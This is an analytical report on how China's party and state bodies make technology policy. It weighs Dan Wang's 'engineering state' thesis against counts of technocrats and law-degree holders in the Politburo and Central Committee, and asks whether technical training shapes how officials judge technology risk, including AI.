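# Scientists, engineers and lawyers in Chinese policymaking on technology risk

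## How China makes technology policy, and the claim that engineers run it

The Chinese Communist Party makes China's main decisions about technology. Ministries, regulators and a national legislature then turn those decisions into plans, rules and laws. Since the 1980s many of the party's top leaders have held engineering degrees, and some Chinese and foreign writers have argued that this training explains how they govern. Dan Wang, a technology analyst who lived in China for six years, made the best-known version of this argument in his book *Breakneck* (2025), where he calls China an "engineering state" and the United States a "lawyerly society". The same contrast can also be used to explain how each country handles dangerous technology, including artificial intelligence (AI).

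### Who decides what

China has two hierarchies, party and government, which run side by side from Beijing down to small towns. At every level the party's leader outranks the government's, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China Primer* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress. These are the national bodies that matter most for technology:

| Body | What it decides |
|---|---|
| Politburo Standing Committee (7 members) | The biggest questions of every kind; it is the top decision-making body |
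| Politburo (24 members elected in 2022) | The party's main policies |
| Central Committee (about 205 full and 171 alternate members) | Party resolutions and changes to the Politburo, at meetings held at least once a year |
| State Council | The work of government: it is the cabinet, with 21 ministries and several commissions |
| Central Science and Technology Commission | National research strategy, major projects and the layout of national laboratories |
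| Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | Rules for online content, data and AI services, and penalties for breaking them |
| National People's Congress (NPC) | Laws, the budget, development plans and top government appointments |
| Chinese Academy of Sciences and Chinese Academy of Engineering | No policy; they do research and advise |

Power is concentrated at the top. The Central Committee formally elects the Politburo, but its meetings mostly confirm what a smaller group has already decided. In October 2026, according to Xinhua's *Communique of the Fifth Plenary Session of the 20th Central Committee* (2026), 162 full members and 117 alternates met for four days, heard Xi Jinping report on the Politburo's work and adopted a resolution on party discipline. ABC News' *China elevates a military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline* (2026) reports that they also added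 a general to the Politburo and confirmed earlier purges. Sing Tao Daily's *中共五中全會閉幕 張升民增選為政治局委員 34名中委及候補中委被撤銷* (2026) lists the 34 people they removed, including Ma Xingrui and Jin Zhuanglong, both veterans of the state aerospace industry. Associated Press' *China expels Politburo member Ma Xingrui in Xi’s anti-corruption campaign* (2026) counts Ma as one of three Politburo members from the 2022 intake to fall.

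Until 2023 the State Council, led by the premier, was in charge of technology strategy. That March the party created the Central Science and Technology Commission and merged several State Council groups into it. Naughton, Cheung and colleagues (2023), in *Reorganization of China's Science and Technology System*, argue that this moved the overall design of science policy from government to party. Unlike the old groups, which mostly coordinated, the commission can make policy and issue documents in its own name. Under the party's official plan (translated in CSET's *Reform Plan for Party and State Institutions*), it also took over two expert panels, one advisory and one on ethics. The party did not need the legislature's consent, because it can set up such bodies alone as long as it leaves the State Council's constituent departments unchanged (NPC Observer, 2023). The commission's director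 is Ding Xuexiang, a vice premier and Standing Committee member (China Daily, 2026), though Naughton and colleagues had expected Xi to chair it.

Three State Council bodies handle much of the rest of technology policy. The Ministry of Science and Technology plans research and houses the new commission's office. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology runs industrial policy, and the National Development and Reform Commission oversees the five-year plans.

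The CAC matters more than any of these for AI rules. It usually leads on regulating chatbots, deepfakes and recommendation algorithms, according to Asia Society's *Technology* (2024), a guide to the institutions and the people in them. The legal scholar Jamie Horsley, in DigiChina's *Behind the Facade of China’s Cyber Super-Regulator* (2022), traces it to the party's propaganda system, where it began in 2011 as an office for cleaning up the internet. It now has one name as a party office and another as a state agency, and it fines companies under the state name. Its director in 2024, Zhuang Rongwen, had spent most of his career in the provincial bureaucracy of Fujian and was also a deputy head of the Propaganda Department. Engineers have served among his deputies, but the agency is still an awkward fit for the idea that engineers run technology policy.

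The NPC has nearly 3,000 delegates who meet each March, and its Standing Committee legislates between those sessions. In August 2026 the committee took up a revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law with a chapter on autonomous vehicles, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). In November it ratified an agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization, as reported in People's Daily's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). China has not passed a general AI law, though a planning official promised on November 3, 2026 to speed up work on one, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). Most binding rules specific to AI have therefore come from agencies.

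The two academies sit under the State Council. The Academy of Sciences has dozens of research institutes and more than 700 Chinese academicians, who hold the title for life. The Academy of Engineering does less research of its own and advises governments on engineering policy. At a meeting of the academies' members in July 2026, Ding urged full implementation of the country's science policies, according to Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier stresses implementation of sci-tech policies for greater self-reliance* (2026). Leaders usually instruct the academies, though the academies can also advise them.

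### Four groups of people

"Scientists versus lawyers" lumps together people with quite different jobs.

Wang mostly has in mind career officials with technical degrees. Ding studied mechanical engineering and worked for over 15 years at a materials research institute in Shanghai before he moved into administration. Zheng Shanjie, who headed the planning commission in 2024, studied the corrosion of chemical equipment and spent 15 years at a cod liver oil factory in Xiamen. The political scientist Cheng Li strictly defines a technocrat as a leader who trained in engineering or natural science and also worked in that profession before taking office. Ding and Zheng both meet this definition, but someone who went straight from an engineering degree into party work does not. Other writers use the word more loosely. Asia Society's guide, for example, applies it to Luo Wen, then head of the market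 regulator, who studied philosophy but knew the electronics industry well.

Working scientists who advise the government are a separate group. They include academicians, laboratory heads and members of the expert panels under the Central Science and Technology Commission. They may persuade officials, but they do not sign regulations. A few become officials themselves. Hou Jianguo, a chemist and academician, served as a vice minister before he became president of the Academy of Sciences.

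Few officials with law degrees have ever practised law, probably mostly because of how Chinese careers work. Universities teach law as a first degree, and a graduate who wants high office normally joins a party or government organ and rises from there. Civil servants are not allowed to practise as lawyers while they serve. Older officials had hardly any legal profession to join, since the party dismantled the bar in the late 1950s and restored it only around 1980. The Chinese degree category of "law" also includes political science and Marxist theory, so a doctorate of law need not involve much law. Xi studied chemical engineering and later did academic work in management and law, so a careless count could classify him as either an engineer or a lawyer.

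Legal scholars, the last group, work in universities and institutes, and some advise on or draft technology rules. Zhi Zhenfeng of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and Dai Xin of Peking University discuss AI legislation in China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026). Zhejiang University produced its own proposed AI law in October 2026. These scholars hold no high office, so a count of the Politburo does not include them, even if they wrote the rule in question.

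### What Wang argues

Wang (2025) begins *Empire of Engineers*, an essay adapted from the book, with who holds power in China. He notes that all nine members of the Standing Committee in 2002 had trained as engineers, and that Xi brought executives from the aerospace and weapons industries into the Politburo in 2022. He contrasts these leaders with an American elite of lawyers who, he says, excel at obstruction.

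He says engineers like to build and are good at it. Since 1980 China has built highways twice the length of the American system. Its high-speed rail network is 20 times as extensive as Japan's, and it has almost as much solar and wind capacity as the rest of the world combined. He credits the engineering state with cities that function, a huge manufacturing base and material gains that reached most of society. He thinks ordinary people's pride in all this is real.

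In Wang's account, the same leaders run into trouble when they try to manage society. They see people "as aggregates, not individuals", and his main examples are the one-child policy and zero-Covid, both of which, he observes, have the target number in the name. He also cites the crackdowns of 2021, when the leadership put pressure on indebted property developers and wiped a trillion dollars off the value of technology companies, then took years to grasp how badly it had frightened investors. Engineers "go hard in one direction", he writes, and when that fails they change direction just as fast. Even the bridges and railways have left heavy debts.

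The essay's link between what officials studied and how they govern rests mainly on one idea: "Engineers often treat social issues as math exercises." If there are too many people, or too many infections, the official looks for a control that brings the number down. Wang compares such leaders to hydraulic engineers who think they can direct human activity by turning valves. The comparison fits his cases, but he does not establish in the essay where the habit comes from. Officials could learn it in engineering courses or from years of running factories, or the party could promote people who already think this way. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, who reviewed the whole book for the IMF (2026), found a similar gap, writing that Wang describes two philosophies of government but does not connect them to their consequences.

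Wang also gives other causes, any of which might be a sufficient explanation without engineers. China has a long tradition of absolute rule, a weak civil society and few legal limits on the state, and he says that the two dozen men of the Politburo are roughly "the only people permitted to do politics". Mao Zedong and his premier, Zhou Enlai, had no engineering training, yet from 1962 Zhou ran a party commission that coordinated 26 ministries to build nuclear weapons and missiles. Naughton and colleagues treat that commission as the model for today's science commission.

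When Wang writes that "China needs lawyers," he means that people need to be able to refuse what the state plans for their bodies, speech and minds. In *How China's engineering mindset has shaped its infrastructure and society*, a PBS broadcast of November 2025, he told Rogin and Mufson that he would like China to be 50 percent more lawyerly. More law graduates in the Politburo would not by themselves give him what he wants, because he thinks Xi's China already has plenty of statutes but lacks rights that bind the party.

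Others made similar claims long before Wang. Luo Longji studied at Columbia University in the 1920s, then returned to China and argued for what he called "expert politics". In 1977 the American political scientist Robert Putnam described a "technocratic mentality", marked partly by confidence in technical solutions to social problems. The philosopher Liu Yongmou surveys this history in *The Benefits of Technocracy in China* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2016). He favours a moderate technocracy because he thinks the realistic alternative for China is authoritarian politics without the expertise. In 2015 the political theorist Daniel Bell praised China's leaders for the competence they gain from years of running cities and provinces. Liu objects that personal ties and loyalty to the party still decide many promotions. He also doubts how much senior officials use their technical knowledge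 once they reach the inner circle, which is as much a problem for Wang's argument as for Bell's.

### Technology risk, and the word *anquan*

Technology risk here means harm from accidents, misuse or loss of control, such as a reactor leak, a pathogen built with a chatbot's help, or an AI system that its operators can no longer stop. It excludes political risk to the party. A chatbot that criticises Xi may alarm the CAC without endangering anybody.

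Chinese uses one word, *anquan* (安全), for both "safety" and "security", which makes the two harder to keep apart. The October 2026 communique (Chinese text in TMTPost's *中国共产党第二十届中央委员会第五次全体会议公报*, 2026) pairs development with *anquan*, which the official English version translates as "security". A few days later, the planning official promised *anquan* standards for the whole life cycle of AI, which would most naturally be translated as "safety standards". The Chinese terms for "cybersecurity" and "national security" also contain the word. So a Chinese document that mentions *anquan* repeatedly may be about hackers, dissent or runaway machines, and readers can tell which only from the harms it names.

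In July 2021 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) opened a cybersecurity review of the ride-hailing company DiDi, two days after DiDi raised $4.4 billion on the New York stock exchange. The agency cited risks to data and national security, later fined the company $1.2 billion, and withheld the full decision on national security grounds. Horsley suspects the agency acted more for political reasons than out of concern about data. If so, a researcher who coded the case as strict regulation of technology risk might well be wrong.

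### Four links to test

Applied to technology risk, Wang's thesis is a chain of four claims, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

1. Office: people with technical training hold the posts that matter.
2. Belief: their training leads them to judge risk differently from people who studied something else.
3. Influence: they have enough say over a decision for their judgement to count.
4. Outcome: the resulting policy differs from what other leaders in the same position would have chosen.

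Ding's case supports some of these claims better than others. He fits the claim about office about as well as anyone could, with a long research career and the top post in science policy. His biography doesn't show whether he weighs a dangerous experiment as a materials researcher would. He has a lot of influence over research strategy, but his influence over AI rules is much less certain because the CAC leads there. To judge whether his background changed outcomes, researchers have to compare many officials or look closely at single decisions, since nobody can observe what a law graduate would have done in his post over the past few years.

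Naughton and colleagues attribute Ding's suitability for the science portfolio to his technical expertise and his personal loyalty to Xi, whom he had served as chief of staff for a decade. If the party picks engineers for high office who are also loyal, or cautious, or fond of big projects, they will differ from other officials even if engineering taught them nothing about risk. Social scientists call this a selection effect. It has no bearing on whether engineers hold high office, which anyone can check against official biographies.

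## How many Chinese leaders are trained as engineers, scientists or lawyers

*Chinese Technocrats 2.0* (Cheng Li, 2022) counts 18 of the 24 members of the 2002 Politburo as technocrats, under a strict definition that requires a technical career as well as a degree. Only two of the 25 members in 2017 met that definition. The share has since risen to about a third, so the description of China's leaders as "three quarters engineers" is out of date.

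Li's series ends in 2017. The figures for 2022 come from MacroPolo, formerly the in-house think tank of the Paulson Institute in Chicago. MacroPolo's *Nanometers over GDP* (2023) gives 69 technocrats among the 205 full members of the Central Committee, 35 percent more than in 2017, and eight in the 24-member Politburo, twice as many as in 2017. These increases imply 2017 figures of about 51 and four.

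| Party congress | Who counted | Technocrats among full Central Committee members | Technocrats in the Politburo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | Li | 2% | – |
| 1987 | Li | 19% | – |
| 1997 | Li | 52% | – |
| 2002 | Li | 44.9% | 18 of 24 |
| 2007 | Li | 31.3% | 13 of 25 |
| 2012 | Li | 21.5% | 4 of 25 |
| 2017 | Li | 17.6% | 2 of 25 |
| 2017 | MacroPolo | about 25% | 4 of 25 |
| 2022 | MacroPolo | 33.7% | 8 of 24 |

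The two counts differ for 2017, the only year they share, so the columns can't be read as one continuous series. Li's percentage comes to about 36 members of the 2017 Central Committee, and MacroPolo's to about 51. Combining Li's figure for 2017 with MacroPolo's for 2022 would suggest that the share nearly doubled in five years, but MacroPolo's figures alone show a rise from a quarter to a third. Li did forecast 32.5 percent for 2022, so the steeper rise may be right by his definition, but he based that forecast on the pool of likely members before the congress, not on a count of actual members.

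The share of technocrats changed most on the Standing Committee. Every member was a technocrat in 1997 and in 2002. By 2012 only one of the seven was (Yu Zhengsheng, a missile engineer), and in 2017 none were. The committee that took office in 2022 had one, Ding Xuexiang.

### From Deng's engineers to Xi's

The communists who won the civil war were mostly peasants and soldiers. In 1955 only 5 percent of high-ranking officials had a junior high school education or better, according to Cheng Li's 2013 study *The Rise of the Legal Profession in the Chinese Leadership*. As late as 1982 the State Council had only one technocrat minister, Li Peng, who ran the electric power industry. Deng Xiaoping, who led China's reforms after Mao's death, wanted people with technical expertise in charge, and the party promoted engineers quickly. By the turn of the century they made up 70 percent of ministers,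 74 percent of provincial party secretaries and 77 percent of governors.

Deng's preference for engineers probably owed a lot to what Chinese universities had taught. Jiang Zemin's generation of leaders often learned engineering in the Soviet bloc in the 1950s, and Hu Jintao's learned it at home in the 1960s. Far fewer people studied law. The People's Republic started out with four colleges of politics and law and closed them during the Cultural Revolution (1966–1976). In 1977 the country enrolled 200 law students, and in the early 1980s it had about 3,000 lawyers for a billion people. When the party looked for graduates in their forties and fifties, it could find plenty of engineers and hardly any lawyers, whatever it thought about how either group reasons.

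Although Hu was a hydraulic engineer, the technocrats' share of the Central Committee fell by half between the congress that made him leader and the one that replaced him. Li mostly attributes this to the Communist Youth League, where many of Hu's protégés had made their careers after studying party affairs, management, law or the humanities. MacroPolo's *The Return of The Technocrats in Chinese Politics* (2022) puts more weight on the supply of candidates, because the officials old enough for high office under Hu had grown up in the Cultural Revolution and many had missed college. It also suggests that an economy growing on trade and investment needed leaders who were good at attracting them. Li adds in an earlier study that when university entrance exams resumed in 1977, the students who had lost those years could choose from a much wider range of subjects. These explanations are compatible,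 and none requires the party to have changed its view of engineers.

Some of the apparent decline also comes from how Li records degrees. In his table of academic majors, engineering and science fall from 55.6 percent of full members in 1997 to 11.1 percent in 2012, while management rises from three people to 33. Li records only a leader's postgraduate subject when it differs from the undergraduate one. By 2012, about three quarters of the Central Committee members who reported on their graduate education had done it part-time, many of them at party schools. An engineer with a part-time master's in management would be counted under management, not engineering.

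Li's two counts for 2012 are hard to reconcile for this reason. His table lists 22 full members who majored in engineering or science, but his technocrat series implies about 44. Even adding all 17 members with a military education, some of it in engineering, brings the first count to only 39. He states the same rule about degrees for both, so he presumably applied it less strictly when he counted technocrats. The technocrat series is the better guide to people's careers, and it shows a real decline, though a more gradual one than the table of majors shows.

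The two sources also differ on when the recovery began. MacroPolo, using 30 years of data on provincial leaders, puts the low point in Hu's second term, which ended in 2012. Li's Central Committee figure was still falling in 2017, five years into Xi's leadership.

By the 2022 congress, technocrats had clearly recovered ground by either measure. MacroPolo found that 25 of China's 31 provinces had a technocrat as party secretary or governor in 2023, up from 11 in 2017. In Xi's second term, 17 of the 30 governors who became party secretaries were technocrats (57 percent), compared with 14 percent in Hu's last term and nearly 88 percent in Jiang's first. MacroPolo attributes this to Xi caring more about securing technology than about growth, and to a new generation, born in the 1960s, that has the training he wants.

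MacroPolo also reports that three quarters of the provincial technocrats on the 2017 Central Committee kept their seats in 2022, compared with only a third of non-technocrats. A strong preference for engineers could explain the gap, but age also has a large effect on who stays on. If the technocrats were younger, some of the gap would have appeared without any such preference.

### How the definition changes the count

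The 2017 Politburo is a good test case because it was small and its members' careers are public. Li counts two technocrats: Ding, who had a long career in materials research, and Guo Shengkun, who studied mineral processing, spent 25 years in the metals industry and ran the state aluminium company before he became the party's head of law and order. MacroPolo counts four, although its definition sounds almost identical to Li's: people who trained and worked in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM).

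Counting everyone with a STEM degree would raise the number again, because it would include Xi and others who never worked as engineers. Counting only each person's latest degree could lower it to zero. Ding took his master's degree at Fudan University's School of Management, and Guo did his later studies in departments of engineering and management, so both might count as managers. A writer could therefore use the same 25 people to argue that engineers have disappeared from the leadership or that they remain in it.

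Xi is the hardest leader to classify. He has an undergraduate degree in chemical engineering but never held a post as an engineer. From 1998 to 2002, while he was a senior leader of Fujian province, he attended a part-time doctoral programme at Tsinghua University and received a doctorate of law, with Marxism as his subject. He therefore has a STEM degree and, on paper, legal training, but he is neither a technocrat nor a lawyer. Li's 2013 study lists him among the leaders with law degrees.

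### Leaders with law degrees

On a visit to China in 1998, Bill Clinton is rumoured to have told his hosts, "You have too many engineers and we have too many lawyers", and to have proposed a trade. Cheng Li repeats the story and argues that by 2013 China no longer needed such a trade. The number of full Central Committee members whose recorded subject was law rose from three in 1997 to 28 in 2012. Li found that 52 of the 376 full and alternate members of the 2012 committee, or 14 percent, held a law degree of some kind.

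He then sorted the 52 by what the degree was worth:

| Type | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Law degree in name only | 12 | Liu Yandong, a vice premier, whose doctorate of law was in politics |
| Trained in law, never practised | 27 | Li Keqiang, the premier, who studied law full-time at Peking University |
| Trained in law and worked in the field | 13 | Cao Jianming, a law professor who became a senior judge and then chief prosecutor |

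The 13 people in the last row make up 3.5 percent of the committee, and even that overstates the share of lawyers, because Li includes judges, prosecutors, law professors and police. One of the 13 is a vice minister of public security who had spent nearly his whole career in law enforcement. In China, all these groups work under the party's direction. Very few of the 13, if any, had represented a client against the state. For a comparison with American politicians who used to practise law, 13 is still a much better starting point than 52.

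Six members of the 2012 Politburo held law degrees, but none came from this last group. Four had law degrees in name only: Xi, Liu, Li Yuanchao and Wang Huning, though Wang had briefly been dean of a law school. Only Li Keqiang had studied law itself full-time. As a student he helped translate the English judge Lord Denning's *The Due Process of Law* into Chinese, but he never worked in the field. The sixth, Sun Zhengcai, had taken a part-time master's in legal theory at the Central Party School. He was also an agronomist, and Cheng Li includes him among that year's four technocrats, so the counts of technocrats and law degree holders overlap.

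Li thought that the new law graduates might one day push for legal and political reform, but he cautioned that Vladimir Putin has a law degree too. He also noted that China was imprisoning Xu Zhiyong, a human rights lawyer with a doctorate from Peking University, while law degrees were becoming a valuable credential for party leaders.

These figures describe the leadership of 2012, before Xi had promoted many engineers, so they are not a reliable guide to the current leadership. At least one of Li's 13 has been promoted since. Shi Taifeng, who taught law at the Central Party School for 20 years, was an alternate member of the Central Committee in 2012 and joined the Politburo in 2022.

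### The aerospace and defence cohort

The engineers who held office in the Jiang and Hu years had mostly studied power, water and construction and rose through local government. Many of the newer ones come from state companies that build rockets, weapons or reactors. MacroPolo counted ten aerospace veterans among the 205 full members of the 2022 Central Committee. Cheng Li observes that these people typically spent two to nine years in local leadership, compared with 15 to 25 for their predecessors.

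Commentators like to talk about the "five" technical people who joined the Politburo in 2022, but they don't mean the same five. Yu (2023), in *China's new scientists*, a paper for the London think tank Chatham House, lists these:

- Chen Jining, an environmental engineer with a doctorate from Imperial College London, who became president of Tsinghua University
- Li Ganjie, a nuclear engineer and former nuclear safety regulator
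- Ma Xingrui, a professor of mechanics who became general manager of China's main state space company
- Yuan Jiajun, who commanded the programme that put the first Chinese astronaut into orbit
- Zhang Guoqing, former chief executive of the arms manufacturer Norinco

Asia Society's *Aerospace Engineers to Communist Party Leaders* is about the defence industry, so its list leaves out Chen and includes Liu Guozhong, who studied artillery engineering. South China Morning Post's *China’s Communist Party looks to science cadres* lists Yu's five and a sixth person, Yin Li, who trained in medicine. Together, the three lists contain seven people. Adding Ding, who was already in the Politburo, makes eight, probably the same eight that MacroPolo counted.

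Yu calls all five people on her list "prominent scientists", but not all of them fit the term well. Chen did postdoctoral research and was a professor. Zhang has a degree in electrical engineering, but the first job in Yu's summary of his career is project manager for the Middle East. According to Asia Society, he spent nearly a decade on arms cooperation and trade with the region, including four years living in Tehran. He knows a lot about selling weapons and running a very large company, but his career offers little evidence of how scientists judge danger. Liu fits the term even less well, since he left the defence industry early and was in local politics by 28.

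Asia Society argues that the older technocrats lost so many years to Mao's political campaigns that their knowledge was out of date by the time they held power, and that "technocrat" is a misleading name for many of them. The new cohort, as a group, had proper careers in demanding industries. If this is right, the engineers in office in the 1990s, when their number peaked, had less practical experience than the smaller number in office now. The share of leaders trained as engineers would then be an unreliable measure of how much engineering expertise goes into government.

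Asia Society also describes how the party vets these people. Officials check applicants' political backgrounds before military engineering schools admit them, and defence companies check graduates again, more thoroughly. Zhang and Li Ganjie joined the party as undergraduates. Ma, Yuan and Zhang also spent years in top posts at very large state firms before moving into local government. The party has been selecting such people for loyalty for three decades by the time they reach the Politburo, so a selection effect is hard to rule out.

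### Academicians in the Central Committee

Working scientists have also gained seats. Cheng Li and Zhao Xiuye of the University of Hong Kong counted 15 academicians on the Central Committee in 2012 and 30 in 2022, according to The Star's *Why leading Chinese scientists are rising to the top*. The article gives these as about 3.5 percent and 8 percent of the membership, but the first figure should be 4 percent (15 of 376), so the share doubled, a slightly smaller increase than the article's percentages suggest. The South China Morning Post reported that Xinhua counted 29 in 2022, up from 25 in 2017, which would place most of the growth before Xi's second term.

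Only seven of the 30 academicians on the committee were full members, and the rest were alternates, who can attend and speak but not vote. None were in the Politburo. Those with real administrative power tend to hold ministerial jobs, like Huai Jinpeng, a computer scientist who was vice minister of industry before he became minister of education. Chen Jie, an AI specialist, is one of his vice ministers and an alternate member of the committee.

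The academies have since been removing some of these people from their lists without announcing it or giving reasons. The Star's article, from April 2026, counts at least six former full or alternate members of the Central Committee who had lost the title since 2012, and treats this as a strong sign of corruption investigations. The latest cases come largely from weapons research. In March 2026 the Chinese Academy of Engineering removed Wu Manqing, Zhao Xiangeng and Wei Yiyin, three scientists who had held senior posts in the defence industry, according to Caixin's *Three Top Defense Scientists Removed From China’s Elite Engineering Academy* (2026). In August the academy removed Vice Admiral Zhao Xiaozhe, an expert in command systems and a full member of the 2022 committee. Liu Guozhi, his predecessor as head of the military's science and technology commission, is also no longer on the Academy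 of Sciences' list, according to Caixin.

### The fall of Ma Xingrui and the 2027 congress

Ma was the most prominent of the aerospace engineers to fall. Authorities announced in April 2026 that they were investigating him, and the party expelled him in July. On November 5 prosecutors announced his indictment for taking what Xinhua's *Former senior Chinese official Ma Xingrui indicted for taking bribes* (2026) calls "extremely large amounts of money and valuables". The accusations cover a series of posts, and AP's *Former Chinese Politburo member Ma Xingrui charged with taking bribes* (2026) lists the state space company and his time as party secretary of Shenzhen among them, so the alleged corruption extends to the career that was supposed to qualify him for office.

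Ma's removal makes little difference to the Politburo's percentages. Since 2022, the body has lost Ma and two generals and gained one general, Zhang Shengmin, which leaves 22 members. If Ma was one of the eight technocrats MacroPolo counted, there are now seven, or 32 percent instead of 33.

The Central Committee has changed much more. IANS's *Empty seats at China's plenum hint at how Xi will remake elite* (2026), which summarises an article in The Diplomat, reports that 37 full members and 15 alternates have been removed since 2022, and that nearly 20 more full members did not attend the October meeting. MacroPolo's figure of 69 of 205 is accurate only for the committee as it was before these changes. Only a new name-by-name count could show whether the purges have hit engineers harder than anyone else. The academy deletions suggest that they have, but the purges have been especially severe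 in the armed forces, and engineers in the weapons industry would be exposed to them whatever they had studied.

The party will choose a new Central Committee at its 21st congress, which the October meeting scheduled for the second half of 2027. *China’s Communist Party pledges tighter discipline ahead of 2027 congress* (Loo, 2026) reports that observers widely expect Xi to win a fourth term there. In 2023 MacroPolo predicted that provincial technocrats who delivered results on technology would be on a fast track for promotion by 2027, but Ma's case shows that such officials can also lose power.

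### What head counts cannot show

Wang's two main examples of engineers mismanaging society date from the two lowest points for technocrats in Li's figures. The leadership adopted the one-child policy around 1980, and in 1982 technocrats still made up only 2 percent of the Central Committee's full members. It pursued zero-Covid from 2020 to 2022, and for most of that time the Politburo had two technocrats. Even the high-speed railways fit poorly, because most of the network opened after 2012, long after the Standing Committee had stopped being all engineers. If leaders' training explained these policies, the dates should match more closely.

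Wang could reply that counting leaders by their training is the wrong approach. Xi has an engineering degree, and his opinion outweighs those of many other Politburo members combined. Leaders without technical training can also take advice from people who have it, including people who don't sit on any committee. These are fair answers, but they shift the argument from who holds office to who has influence, which can't be determined from a list of degrees.

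The lists also cover few officials. The party's personnel department directly manages about 3,000 senior officials, several times the membership of the Central Committee, according to Asia Society's *IBB Elite Politics* (2026). The people who draft technical standards or inspect laboratories are often more junior than those 3,000. Of MacroPolo's 69 technocrats, 36 were provincial leaders. MacroPolo's best example of what such a leader does is Xu Dazhe, who worked in the aerospace industry for 32 years before becoming governor and then party secretary of Hunan. He courted aerospace companies, promoted uses for China's satellite navigation system and made every member of the province's top party committee oversee a supply chain. His background clearly influenced what he promoted, but this is evidence about industrial policy, not about how he would have handled a technology that might hurt people.

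Party discipline may be a simpler explanation for some of the behaviour that Wang attributes to an engineer's education, such as a fixation on numerical targets. Jean Christopher Mittelstaedt, a China scholar at the University of Zurich, told Loo that the party now punishes officials both for mistakes and for doing nothing, so they document everything, chase rankings and concentrate on "reporting the numbers the superiors want". This explanation applies just as well to officials who did not study engineering.

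## Whether technical training changes how people judge risk

An engineering degree matters for technology policy only if engineers judge danger differently from other people. Wang thinks they do, and told Freakonomics Radio that engineers "cannot restrain themselves from treating society as just another big optimization problem". If he is right, the habit could come from engineering courses, the kind of people who choose them, first jobs or friendships made at university.

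### Courses, temperament, careers and classmates

Engineering students learn to express a problem as a quantity, set a target and find the cheapest design that meets it. They also learn about tolerances (how far a part can depart from its specification before it becomes unsafe) and how to work out why something broke. Law students study who had the authority to act, who suffered harm and who has to pay. Some Chinese engineers wanted to apply their methods directly to government. Qian Xuesen, the father of China's space programme, likened the government to the design department of an aerospace organisation and wanted mostly scientists and engineers to staff it, according to Sinica Podcast's *Time Capsule*. If training causes engineers and lawyers to judge risk differently, students of the two subjects should have similar attitudes to risk when they enrol and different ones when they graduate.

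There is a little evidence that technical training changes how people judge risk, though not from China. Robert Putnam's 1977 study of technocrats, which Liu Yongmou summarises in Issues in Science and Technology, found that economists cared more about politics, equality and social justice than engineers did. By 2016 the historian Richard Olson thought the two groups had more or less swapped places, because engineering courses had begun to cover social questions while economics had become more mathematical. If Olson is right, what students learn matters, so any theory about engineers would have to account for when they studied, and China's current leaders took their degrees decades ago.

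The main rival explanation to training is temperament. The sociologists Diego Gambetta and Steffen Hertog, who studied the backgrounds of Islamist militants, argue that engineering is "more attractive to individuals seeking cognitive 'closure' and clear-cut answers". The journalist James Palmer quotes them in *China's Overrated Technocrats* (Foreign Policy, 2019), and the blog post *The enigma remains greater than the answers* (Thingfinder, 2019) reproduces the passage. If they are right, a survey would find the gap between engineering students and others on the first day of university, and it wouldn't grow. In China the gap should also differ between generations. Engineers of Jiang Zemin's age had few other subjects to choose from, so their degrees are weak evidence of their temperament. People who chose engineering in the 1980s, when they could have studied something else, should fit the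 stereotype better.

Early jobs might affect how people judge risk more than technical training does. At a state company, young engineers and accountants both get deadlines and output targets from above, and both learn that their careers depend on finishing the project. If jobs matter more, an accountant with 20 years at an arms manufacturer should judge risk much as the engineers there do, and Xi, who has an engineering degree but never worked as an engineer, should judge it like other party officials. The kind of job should matter too, because someone who inspects reactors learns very different things about danger from someone who sells artillery, even if they studied the same subject.

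Universities also introduce people to each other. Hu Jintao and Xi both studied at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and, according to Asia Society, the defence engineers who joined the Politburo in 2022 had similar schooling. Former classmates can promote each other and trust each other's advice without having learned any particular attitude to risk. If networks matter more than training, Tsinghua's law graduates should side with its engineers more often than engineers from other universities do. Tsinghua graduates' influence should also shrink when a patron loses power.

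If the party ever wanted more cautious officials, it would need to know whether engineering training makes people less cautious or whether cautious people avoid engineering in the first place. In the second case, rewriting the engineering curriculum would achieve very little.

### Build first or test first

Even if courses do shape engineers, it isn't obvious how an engineer would handle a dangerous new technology. One who trusts technical fixes would build it and repair faults as they appear, while one who took failure analysis to heart would delay the launch until it had been tested and had working backups and a way to shut it down. Lawyers are no easier to predict. They might delay a technology for years with hearings and lawsuits, or allow it once someone had signed the forms and accepted liability. *Dan Wang on What China and America Can Learn from Each Other*, an interview by the economist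 Tyler Cowen for Conversations with Tyler, includes a question about whether a more lawyerly China would restrain the state or just give it new tools for oppression.

Writers on China use engineering to explain opposite kinds of behaviour. MacroPolo describes technocrats as "more apolitical and focused on problem-solving" than other officials and credits them with making the party more pragmatic. Palmer thinks that engineers raised on a strong ideology can be among the most rigid thinkers. Wang says that engineers go hard in one direction and then change course just as fast, which could account for both stubbornness and retreat. A theory that lets people blame engineers if China rushes a technology out and credit them if China holds it back for testing doesn't explain either decision.

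To be useful, the theory has to predict which risks engineers will accept and which they will reject. One version might be that engineers accept risks they can measure, while lawyers accept risks for which somebody is liable. Engineers would then approve a driverless car with a known crash rate even if no court had settled who pays for the crashes, and lawyers would object. Lawyers would approve an AI model whose failure rate nobody can estimate if its developer had promised to pay for any damage, and engineers would object. This version may well be wrong, but researchers could test it fairly cheaply by showing both groups the same descriptions and changing only whether the risk can be measured and whether somebody is liable.

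### The case against arguing from degrees

Palmer mainly argues that the struggle for power inside the party has shaped China's leaders more than their education has. In Foreign Policy, he points out that Xi's engineering course included an unusually large number of classes on Marxism, as was common at the end of the Cultural Revolution. Xi's first job was as personal secretary to Geng Biao, a senior official and a friend of his father. Four of the other six members of the Standing Committee in 2019 had gone into official posts almost straight from their first degrees. Palmer also cites research by Vivek Wadhwa and others that rated Chinese engineering education, especially before 2010, well below international standards. All this counts against the idea that their courses shaped these leaders, since their technical training was limited.

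Palmer's best counterexample is Zhou Yongkang, who had a real technical career. He was a geologist who still led field teams in the 1990s, when he was already an official. He later ran domestic security, and Palmer, as quoted by Thingfinder, calls him one of the most fiercely ideological leaders of his time.

Palmer weakens his case that degrees matter little by also suggesting that engineering degrees help to explain repression. In his view, engineering training encourages people to treat an ideology as a toolbox for every problem, and this produced the cruelties of the Maoist era. But hardly any of Mao's officials were engineers. His claim that degrees matter little is stronger, though it was easier to make in 2019, when the Politburo had very few technocrats, than it is now.

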